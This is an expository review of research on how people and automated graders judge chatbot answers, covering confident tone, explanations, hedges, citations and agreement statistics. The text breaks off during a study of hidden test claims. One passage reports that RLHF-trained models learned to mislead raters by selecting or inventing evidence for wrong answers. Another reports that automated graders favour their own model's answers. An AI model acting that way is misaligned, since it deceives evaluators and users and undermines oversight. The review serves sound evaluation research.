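# Comparing chatbot answers to expert questions: separating factual accuracy from fluency and confident tone

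## What a side-by-side comparison measures

In a side-by-side comparison of chatbots, a rater reads two answers to the same question, usually from different systems, and says which is better. Researchers combine large numbers of these judgments into public rankings, and developers use the judgments to train new models. The rater may be a member of the public, a domain expert (someone with professional or research training in the subject) or an automated grader (a language model instructed to compare or score answers).

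A side-by-side verdict is only as reliable as the rater's ability to check the answers. A patient who asks how to manage a blood thinner before an operation usually can't check the replies, and instead judges them by how clear, detailed and confident they sound. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, warn that a fluent, authoritative tone can make omissions and outdated information hard for patients to notice.

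Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people without expertise can tell right chatbot answers from wrong ones. In three experiments, 122 participants read chatbot answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher probability only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old now, but the result mostly reflects readers' lack of expertise, which has not changed.

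### What can differ between two answers

Factual accuracy is whether the statements in an answer are true. Completeness is whether the answer contains what a correct answer needs. Fluency is how smoothly and clearly it reads, and assertiveness is how certain it sounds. Suppose someone asks whether sound travels faster in air or in water, and a chatbot replies, "In air, because water is denser and slows the wave down." The reply is fluent and assertive but false, because sound travels about four times as fast in water.

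Missing content is harder to notice than a false statement. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, one chatbot answer explained how often doctors should monitor an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery. The surgeons marked it down because it put too little emphasis on adjusting the interval to the aneurysm's size and growth and the patient's symptoms. A patient would notice this gap only if they already knew that these factors matter.

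Calibration is how closely the confidence a chatbot expresses matches how often it is right, so it can only be measured over many answers. If a chatbot states 80% confidence in a hundred answers and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Steyvers and colleagues use a standard measure called expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. A rater comparing a single pair of answers cannot measure calibration and sees only how assertive each answer sounds. Assertiveness can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models' stated certainty had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.124 at most), and they presented 88.4% of one graded class of errors with high confidence.

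### What the rater sees

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees the question and both answers and picks one answer, though some designs allow a tie. If the instruction is to choose the better answer, the result is an overall preference, and nobody can tell afterwards which property decided it. In separate scoring, the rater sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 5, for either general quality or a named dimension. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each ideally a single requirement that an answer either meets or doesn't. The rater checks the answer against each criterion and the points are added up, sometimes with deductions for errors.

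What to rate and how to rate it are separate choices, so a rater can compare two answers on accuracy alone. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues treated correctness, completeness and fluency as separate criteria under every rating method. Raters saw eight texts by four models, all answering a question about a passage from a company's internal website, along with the passage itself. One group compared all 28 possible pairs, another scored each text alone, and another answered yes, no or "I don't know" to whether a text met each criterion. GPT-4 came first under every method, but second place went to Luminous-Base in the pairwise comparisons and to Llama 2 in the other formats. With five people per method, some of that may be noise.

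The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a theory of pairwise comparison in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He reasoned that a person's impression of a thing fluctuates from one occasion to the next, so the proportion of times people judge A better than B shows how far apart the two are on a scale. In the simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate equally, A is one standard deviation above B if people prefer it 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns chatbot votes into rankings, rests on a similar idea. Thurstone first required the attribute being compared to be specified, such as weight or the excellence of handwriting, whereas asking only which chatbot answer is "better" leaves each rater to choose the attribute.

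Most designs also hide which model wrote which answer, which is useful because raters' beliefs about a model can affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models to work with, after showing them a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the quality of the work depended only on the real model. The tasks were making an image, a job-application message and some joke acronyms, so the experiment does not directly test technical answers, but raters who cannot check an answer have, if anything, more reason to rely on reputation.

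Labels affect automated graders too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels raised the Gemini model's preference for text marked as Claude's from 11% to 51%. In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) found that raised expectations led both people and language models to judge suggestions of equal quality more favorably.

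Removing a model's name from an answer does not fully hide which model wrote it. Zhong and colleagues removed model names, branding and formatting symbols before their surgeons saw the answers, but cautioned that a model's style might still identify it. This concern has some support for automated graders. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight of them on 200 questions, and most of their tendency to favour their own model's answers remained when the names were hidden. The graders may recognise the style or simply like it, but the bias distorts the ranking in both cases.

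### Measuring agreement between raters

When several raters have judged the same answers, researchers usually report how far they agree. The simplest figure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters gave the same verdict. It has an obvious weakness, which is that two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (Po − Pc) / (1 − Pc)

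Here Po is the observed agreement, and Pc is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each was healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%. But one had said yes 58 times and the other 53 times. Two raters who said yes that often at random would agree in 86% of cases, with both saying yes in (58/60) × (53/60) and both saying no in (2/60) × (7/60). Kappa is therefore only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then changed the agreed cases to an almost even split of 27 yes and 26 no, and kept the seven disagreements. Agreement was still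 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

Kappa in this form treats every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa is better suited to an ordered scale because it penalises a two-point gap more than a one-point gap. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or noise. Its value depends on whether it is calculated for a single rating or for an average of several. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a modest 0.49 to 0.55 for a single human rating and an acceptable value for the average across raters. Under the usual formula, a value of 0.5 for a single rating becomes 0.75 for the mean of three.

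Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for incomplete data and for different kinds of scale. It can be high even when exact agreement is low. The three automated graders in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, gave identical scores on a five-point scale only 59% of the time. Alpha was still 0.82, because 92% of their scores were within a point of each other and the ordinal version of alpha counts small differences as less serious than large ones.

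The vascular surgery study shows the reverse, which is more worrying for accuracy. Zhong and colleagues put 22 patient questions to five public chatbots in May 2026, and two experienced vascular surgeons independently scored the 110 answers. The surgeons used the study's own clinical rubrics to rate agreement with medical guidelines and possible risk to the patient, each from 0 to 2. The other scales included one for general quality and a set of criteria from the medical journal *JAMA* for whether a text shows its authorship, sources and date.

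| Scale | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline concordance | 98.2% | 0.491 |
| Clinical-risk flag | 98.2% | 0.491 |
| General quality | 93.6% | 0.829 |
| *JAMA* criteria | 89.1% | 0.898 |

The scales with the highest raw agreement have the lowest kappa because nearly every answer got the same clinical score. After a senior surgeon settled the disagreements, 107 of the 110 answers had full marks for guideline concordance. The agreement figures are consistent with each surgeon marking down two answers, only one of which was the same, giving 108 agreements out of 110 and a kappa of 0.49. If so, only three answers provide evidence on whether the two surgeons notice the same problems. The 95% confidence interval for kappa is therefore wide, running from about −0.02 to 1.00, or from roughly chance agreement to perfect agreement.

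Kappa is arguably too harsh here. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows that it drops when one category dominates, while an alternative statistic, AC1, stays close to the raw agreement. Another adjusted index, which Kowalska and colleagues describe, is twice the observed agreement minus one, and would be 0.96 for the surgeons. That is a fair description of how often they gave the same score, but it is very little help in judging whether they would catch the same mistakes. The agreement within each category, which Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting alongside kappa, is more informative. On the pattern just described, it would be 99% for answers with full marks and 50% for answers marked down.

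The five chatbots differed significantly on general quality and on the *JAMA* criteria, and Grok-4.3 had the highest average on both. The study found no significant difference on guideline concordance, the scale closest to factual accuracy. Zhong and colleagues say the scores were too tightly clustered at the top to support any conclusion about safety.

### Three ways to test a rating method

The main difficulty is that raters can agree for the wrong reasons, which better statistics would not fix. If two raters always choose the longer answer without checking any facts, they agree every time and kappa is high. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of rating methods on legal work, therefore uses agreement as only one of three tests of a method. The other two test whether raters identify known right answers and whether they detect differences in quality that the researchers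 deliberately introduced.

Automated graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which deals with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three automated graders agreed more closely on the comprehensiveness of answers (alpha 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09). But each grader's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. Part of that weakness must come from the humans, since the average score of people who hardly agree is an unreliable standard. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the clinicians agreed substantially, if unevenly, and all four automated graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician on the same 50 answers. Such graders could all pass answers that a careful doctor would fail.

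A test against known answers avoids this problem. The researcher pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and counts how often the rater prefers the correct one. A rater who responds only to style will do no better than chance unless style happens to correlate with correctness. The 59 to 60% that Steyvers and colleagues found is a result of this type, though their participants rated answers one at a time. The test requires a known answer, which much professional work lacks. Substitutes such as the outcome of a court case can mislead. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief may lose because the facts were bad.

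When there is no answer key, researchers can produce answers with an intended difference in quality. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, so they knew in advance which should win. But a change in quality usually brings other changes (their better documents were also longer), and raters may respond to those. For factual accuracy, researchers can avoid this fairly simply by changing one fact in an answer and leaving the rest of the wording alone. A preference for the true version can then hardly come from fluency or tone. A harder test, which is closer to a comparison of two real chatbots, puts the error in the answer that reads better.

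## How confident tone and polish change human ratings

A rater who prefers a wrong answer may have missed the error, or may have seen it and liked the answer anyway, and we can't tell which from an overall preference alone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to find out what such judgments depend on by showing the same chatbot answers to two groups of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One group looked for specific errors. The other rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

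### What goes into an overall score

The first group answered yes or no to whether each text contained each of ten types of error. Four concern the content: factual errors, self-contradiction, going off topic, and misrepresenting information in the request, which Hosking and colleagues call inconsistency. The others are refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a required format or length, repetition, bad grammar or spelling, harmful content, and exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four models of the time (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command), and the rest were the datasets' own reference texts.

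Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here each e records whether raters found a given type of error, each w is the expected drop in the score when they did, and b is the expected score of an answer with no errors. The experiment used a version called Lasso, which sets a weight to zero if that error adds too little to the prediction. Six error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it far less. The other four types occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the experiment can't show that raters are indifferent to, for example, harmful content.

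Raters may care about truth and still fail to mark an answer down for a factual error, because they may not notice it. Refusals are easy to see, but factual errors take work to find. The agreement figures fit this explanation. Among the raters who looked for errors, agreement on the chance-adjusted statistic AC1 was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors.

An answer's other flaws may affect how raters judge its factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues included control pairs in which one answer was the same model's response to a different request. Such an answer should get a low mark for relevance but not for factual accuracy, since a true statement about making gin is still true if the user asked about bicycles. Raters were also instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They scored the off-topic answer lower overall more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention,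 but they also marked it as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick first impression and then find faults to match it. Psychologists call this kind of influence a halo effect.

Checking an answer for errors also affects the overall score a rater then gives it. For almost every error type, overall scores from people who had checked for errors followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had seen no checklist.

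### The same models in a different tone

To test tone directly, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the models' prompts. One told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, and another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a fifth set of answers had no added instruction. The models were the same four plus Llama 2 13B. Because an instruction about tone may also change how many mistakes a model makes, the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves and used their verdicts as an estimate of the truth.

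| Tone instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They missed many errors in the other answers too, although they had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The pay may partly explain this. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and at the median rate of just over £13 an hour, that leaves less than three minutes to check two texts for every type of error.

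The researchers' column calls for some caution because they knew what they were testing and the 300 examples were spread over five kinds of instruction. The percentages fit 6 wrong answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so the apparent rise in errors with assertiveness could be chance. The comparison also leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. The table is fairly good evidence that the assertive answers were no more accurate than the cautious ones, and that crowdworkers still flagged less than a third as many.

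The results for the cautious answers are harder to interpret. Crowdworkers flagged more errors in them than in the ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The gap between the two columns is smallest here. This could mean that crowdworkers detected errors better, or equally that they distrusted hesitant answers in general, since the two error rates can be close even if the crowdworkers flagged the wrong texts.

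Complex language had no comparable effect, and crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones. But perceived quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, because a good answer may seem more assertive. They also noticed that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the Command models at the same level of quality. They offer this as preliminary evidence that training on human ratings increases assertiveness, but the models also differed in other ways.

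### Raters who had the means to check

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they should rely less on tone when judging answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 12 programmers questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For each question, participants compared the human answer with an identically formatted one from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They could search the web and test code, but not look up the original thread or ask ChatGPT.

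Participants preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.82% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77.27% contained misinformation. These percentages are less precise than their decimals imply, since a third of 56 comparisons is only about 20 choices. ChatGPT also answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so a person who ignored accuracy when choosing its answers would pick a wrong one about 62% of the time. The 77% figure is therefore less surprising than it looks, but it is no evidence that accuracy guided these choices. Participants failed to recognise 39.34% of the incorrect answers.

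When Kabir and colleagues interviewed the participants about their preferences, 10 of the 12 named correctness as the main factor, which suggests that most missed the errors rather than knowingly accepting them. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations had made them believe wrong answers, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Four liked its polite and well-structured language. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something", but two others preferred the casual style of the human answers.

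In a separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT's answers contained about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human ones. The two did not differ significantly in their use of words expressing certainty, such as "always". A chatbot can apparently sound confident just by expressing less doubt than a person would.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well raters judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on an automatic imitation of human ratings. In the reading task, 35 raters had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their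 own test cases. The models were small, built on Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. On reading questions that both versions got wrong, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it, a rise of 24 percentage points. The rise for programming was 18 points. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because their raters tended to check code with a few simple tests, so the training signal was not strictly human feedback. The trained reading model also selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers. The result is therefore about persuasiveness in general, not just tone, when raters have a tight time limit.

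Developers have since replaced all of these models, so their error rates don't show how often current chatbots make mistakes. Readers' responses to an explanation or a hedge depend less on the model, and several newer experiments have tested those responses.

### Explanations and their length

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to go along with both right and wrong answers. People who saw a wrong answer with an explanation answered correctly only 17.2% of the time.

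Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction. So readers who don't know the subject can use some signs of error, if those signs appear in the text or in a linked source.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that their participants, who were high-school graduates, almost certainly couldn't solve. Each question came with an answer by the model DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The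 acceptance rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

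Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because the full trace led to the same share of correct judgments. The two versions differed in the kind of mistake people made. People who saw the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, while people who saw both sides were the least likely to accept a wrong one, which is the more serious mistake in medicine or engineering. Each acceptance rate is based on just under 100 judgments, so the difference between any two has a standard error of about seven points. The changes in the column for wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

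Explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Predicting a model's answers is a different task from judging whether they are right, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar.

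The best evidence on length comes from a second set of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 179 participants. They wrote nine explanations for each answer, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence, and each participant saw one version per question. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third and shortest kind gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, without reasons. Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers without reasons least. Yet the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were paired, participants had given the right one a higher probability of being correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons.

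Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found a less regular pattern with a newer model, GPT-5. They asked 24 professionals to judge its answers to 15 logic and reasoning questions. Seven of the answers had a false conclusion attached to otherwise intact reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that longer answers are more convincing. The short, medium and long answers were to different questions, and each group had only two or three wrong answers, so the errors in the medium-length answers may just have been easier to spot. All the answers were under about 150 words, far shorter than many technical replies.

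### Hedged answers

Readers respond to hedges. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the lowest probabilities to answers introduced with "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to "I am sure". This held for all three models and for both multiple-choice and trivia questions. Other ways of showing uncertainty may have less effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants' confidence in a model's answers did not differ significantly between a baseline and three displays that showed uncertainty at different levels of detail, with averages all between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5. The researchers suspect that people based their ratings on uncertainty information that was much the same in every condition.

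People may prefer a confident chatbot reply to one that hedges, even when the hedge is honest. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested an extreme case by giving 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies about events too recent for the model to know. One reply admitted that it might not know, and the other confidently gave false information. The instructions explained this difference, so participants didn't have to detect the falsehood, but they still chose the false reply in 69.6% of cases. In a second experiment, participants had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen reply was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They chose the false reply in 68.25% of cases.

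People can also prefer an answer that they know is wrong. But the participants' choice had no real consequences, and an admission of ignorance gives the reader nothing to use, much like the refusals that Hosking's raters disliked. A hedged answer that still contains the information might do much better. Participants also rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said that admitting a lack of knowledge increased their trust in ChatGPT.

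Readers can also prefer texts that sound less certain. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared professional fact-checks of COVID-19 claims with versions by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Across the whole collection, the models' texts expressed somewhat less certainty than the human ones. In 495 blind comparisons, 99 readers still preferred the models' texts about 62% of the time on each of clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. They liked the focused presentation, neutral tone and professional appearance. So polish doesn't depend on assertiveness, and a study that controls only for confident wording will miss part of the influence of polish. Such preferences may be strongest when readers don't know the source. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) found that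 people's general preference for AI answers shrank considerably once they learned the source.

### Citations in answers for researchers

Citations should be a better guide than tone because a reader can follow them, but they can also impress a reader who never opens the source. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses how researchers voted on cited answers to scientific questions. It uses 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers voted on answers from 23 models, and 169 from ResearchQA, where 31 annotators with or working towards doctorates compared GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

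Hou and colleagues measured the variety of an answer's sources by entropy, which is 0 if every citation points to the same source and rises as the citations spread over more sources. Four citations to four different papers give a value of 2. The researchers then estimated, for each feature, how an answer's chance of winning changed when it exceeded its rival by one standard deviation (a typical amount of difference) and the other features were equal.

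| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

Researchers seem to reward a range of sources and dislike text crowded with citations. They also penalise citations that have no entry in the reference list, and entries that the text never cites. These preferences are sensible and require no subject knowledge. The large effect of length in ResearchQA is harder to trust. Only two models were compared, so if one wrote longer answers and was also better, its quality would look like a preference for length.

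The public may respond differently. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on chatbots that search the web, users favoured answers with more citations. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of extra citations with the variety of sources held constant, and an answer with more citations will often have more sources too. All these results are correlations, and the features in the table don't include whether a cited paper supports the claim beside it. The researchers in both collections had access to the sources, but their votes don't show whether they read them.

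### Separating bias from merit

Clear writing and a confident tone can be good reasons to rate an answer higher. A programmer can use a well-organised reply sooner than a muddled one. If a chatbot is nearly always right when it sounds sure, it is reasonable for a rater to trust its confident answers.

Steyvers and colleagues provide evidence that tone can be informative. They kept only the ratings from their second set of experiments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In these ratings, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Because the researchers sorted existing ratings and did not test a chatbot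 that hedged this way throughout, participants had no chance to learn that such hedges were reliable.

A more confident tone helps raters if it leads them to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. If acceptance of both rises by the same amount, the tone has only biased raters toward trusting answers. To test which happens, an experiment needs right and wrong answers whose correctness is already known, and it must change their style without changing their content.

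Most of the studies above meet only part of this requirement. The answers compared in the SciArena votes and the Stack Overflow comparisons differ in many ways at once. Hosking's tone instructions also changed the content, so the researchers had to check the facts again. Kim and Palod kept the answer fixed and varied what came with it, but an explanation contains reasons, and a reader may be right to be convinced by a good one.

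Even rewriting one answer to sound more or less confident can change its content. Steyvers and colleagues used a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to give a long answer that sounded unsure, it suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is false for carts that are stuck together. A reader who trusted that version less would be reacting to the physics error as well as the unsure tone. The versions that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence avoid this problem because they differ only in how sure the model says it is.

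A researcher could write four versions of each longer technical answer: true and plain, true and polished, false and plain, and false and polished. An editor would polish the wording without adding or removing claims, and a domain expert would check that the claims were unchanged. Comparing the two true versions shows how much raters value good writing, which is a legitimate preference if they are asked which answer they would rather receive. Comparing the plain, true version with the polished, false one shows whether that preference overrides accuracy. A rater scoring factual accuracy should always choose the plain, true version. If raters are giving an overall preference, the researcher has to specify in the instructions how much a false statement should count against an otherwise better-written answer.

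## What domain experts catch and where they disagree

Many of the raters in these experiments knew too little about the subject to check the answers. Hiring domain experts helps, because they notice false statements and missing content that other readers overlook. But experts also miss many errors, and two experts reading the same answer often disagree about whether it contains an error.

### What experts give as their reasons

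Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, including biology, economics and law. For each pair of answers to a Reddit question, an expert chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why. In 75 pairs, GPT-3 had written one answer and a Reddit user the other, and in the remaining 65, Reddit users had written both. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 explanations from the pairs with a GPT-3 answer, alongside 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web before answering.

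Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Experts gave completeness as a decisive reason 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers were more likely to decide on conciseness or specific detail. One expert rejected an answer because of the false claim that blood thinners break down clots. Another noticed that two answers about baldness left out genetics, an omission only a reader who already knows the causes can see. The crowdworkers mostly judged accuracy by looking for support in the documents that came with the answer, which covered only part of it.

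The two groups worked under different conditions, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The experts' form asked whether each answer contained false information and whether it dealt with every part of the question. The crowdworkers' comments were optional and averaged 46 words, compared with 174 for the experts. The groups also judged different questions and different models, and a difference of 12 to 6 could be due to chance. The counts are good evidence that experts think about accuracy when asked to, but they don't show how many errors each group would have found in the same answers.

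Experts also respond to style. In both groups, the most common deciding reason was that an answer was easy to understand. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other about 80% of the time. Longer answers may be more complete, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues think the experts disagreed mainly because they gave different weight to qualities such as completeness and conciseness. They therefore recommend rating these qualities separately instead of asking for one overall verdict.

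### Agreeing on the winner but not on the errors

The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School answers doctors' questions about medication. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compares the centre's replies to 70 consecutive queries from 2023 with replies from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. Three doctors rated every pair without being told which reply was which. They were a beginner with one year of professional experience, an advanced rater with four, and an expert clinical pharmacologist with 23.

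| Verdict | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found false information in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found false information in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The doctors agreed much more about which answers they preferred (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943) than about which contained false information (0.486). Only three of their 210 preferences went to the chatbot. An alpha of 0.486 over all 140 answers means that the doctors disagreed about false information in 43 of them, and at least 22 of those must have been chatbot answers. The expert flagged 39 chatbot answers and the advanced rater flagged 23, so the expert saw an error in at least 16 that the advanced rater did not flag.

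The two alphas make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. The alpha of 0.943 is consistent with votes recorded as "answer A" or "answer B", with the answers shown in random order. If the same votes were recorded as "physician" or "chatbot", alpha would be about zero, because nearly all would fall into one category, as with the dogs' eyes in the earlier example. Raw agreement is easier to compare. On average, two of the doctors agreed 97% of the time on which answer was better and about 80% of the time on whether an answer contained false information.

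Even so, the preferences contain almost no information about where the errors are. The expert preferred the physicians' answer in all 70 cases, including 31 where the expert had found nothing false in the chatbot's answer and 12 where the expert had found something false in the physicians' answer. Someone who saw only the preferences would learn that the physicians' answers were better in general, but not that one chatbot answer called tazobactam, a drug given alongside an antibiotic, a sedative, or that another called a brand of insulin a painkiller.

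This matters more when the two sources are closer in quality. A hospital choosing between two good chatbots could pick the one that wins most comparisons without learning that its mistakes, though rarer, are more dangerous. To find out, the hospital has to ask raters about errors directly, and the Hannover results suggest that one rater is not enough.

How much experience helped is less clear. The expert flagged the most errors, but the beginner flagged more than the advanced rater. With only one doctor at each level, these differences may reflect the individual doctors rather than their experience. There was also no answer key, so some of the flagged errors could be false alarms. The raters' comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as false information, which helps explain why the expert flagged 17.1% of the physicians' answers. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what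 counts as an error, and clearer instructions might have removed it.

The near-unanimous preference is also somewhat suspect. The three doctors co-wrote the paper, and each identified the chatbot's answer in at least 69 of the 70 pairs. The chatbot's answers can't have been hard to recognise, since their median length was 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that a dislike of AI advice may have influenced the ratings.

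### Experts tested on known errors

Neither study can show how many errors experts miss, because nobody had a complete list of them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, addressed this problem by hiding claims with known answers among those that specialists checked. The claims were sentences from long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with at least one first-author paper in their area. They wrote the research questions, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

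The specialists checked 621 claims, of which 143 were tests. The researchers made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

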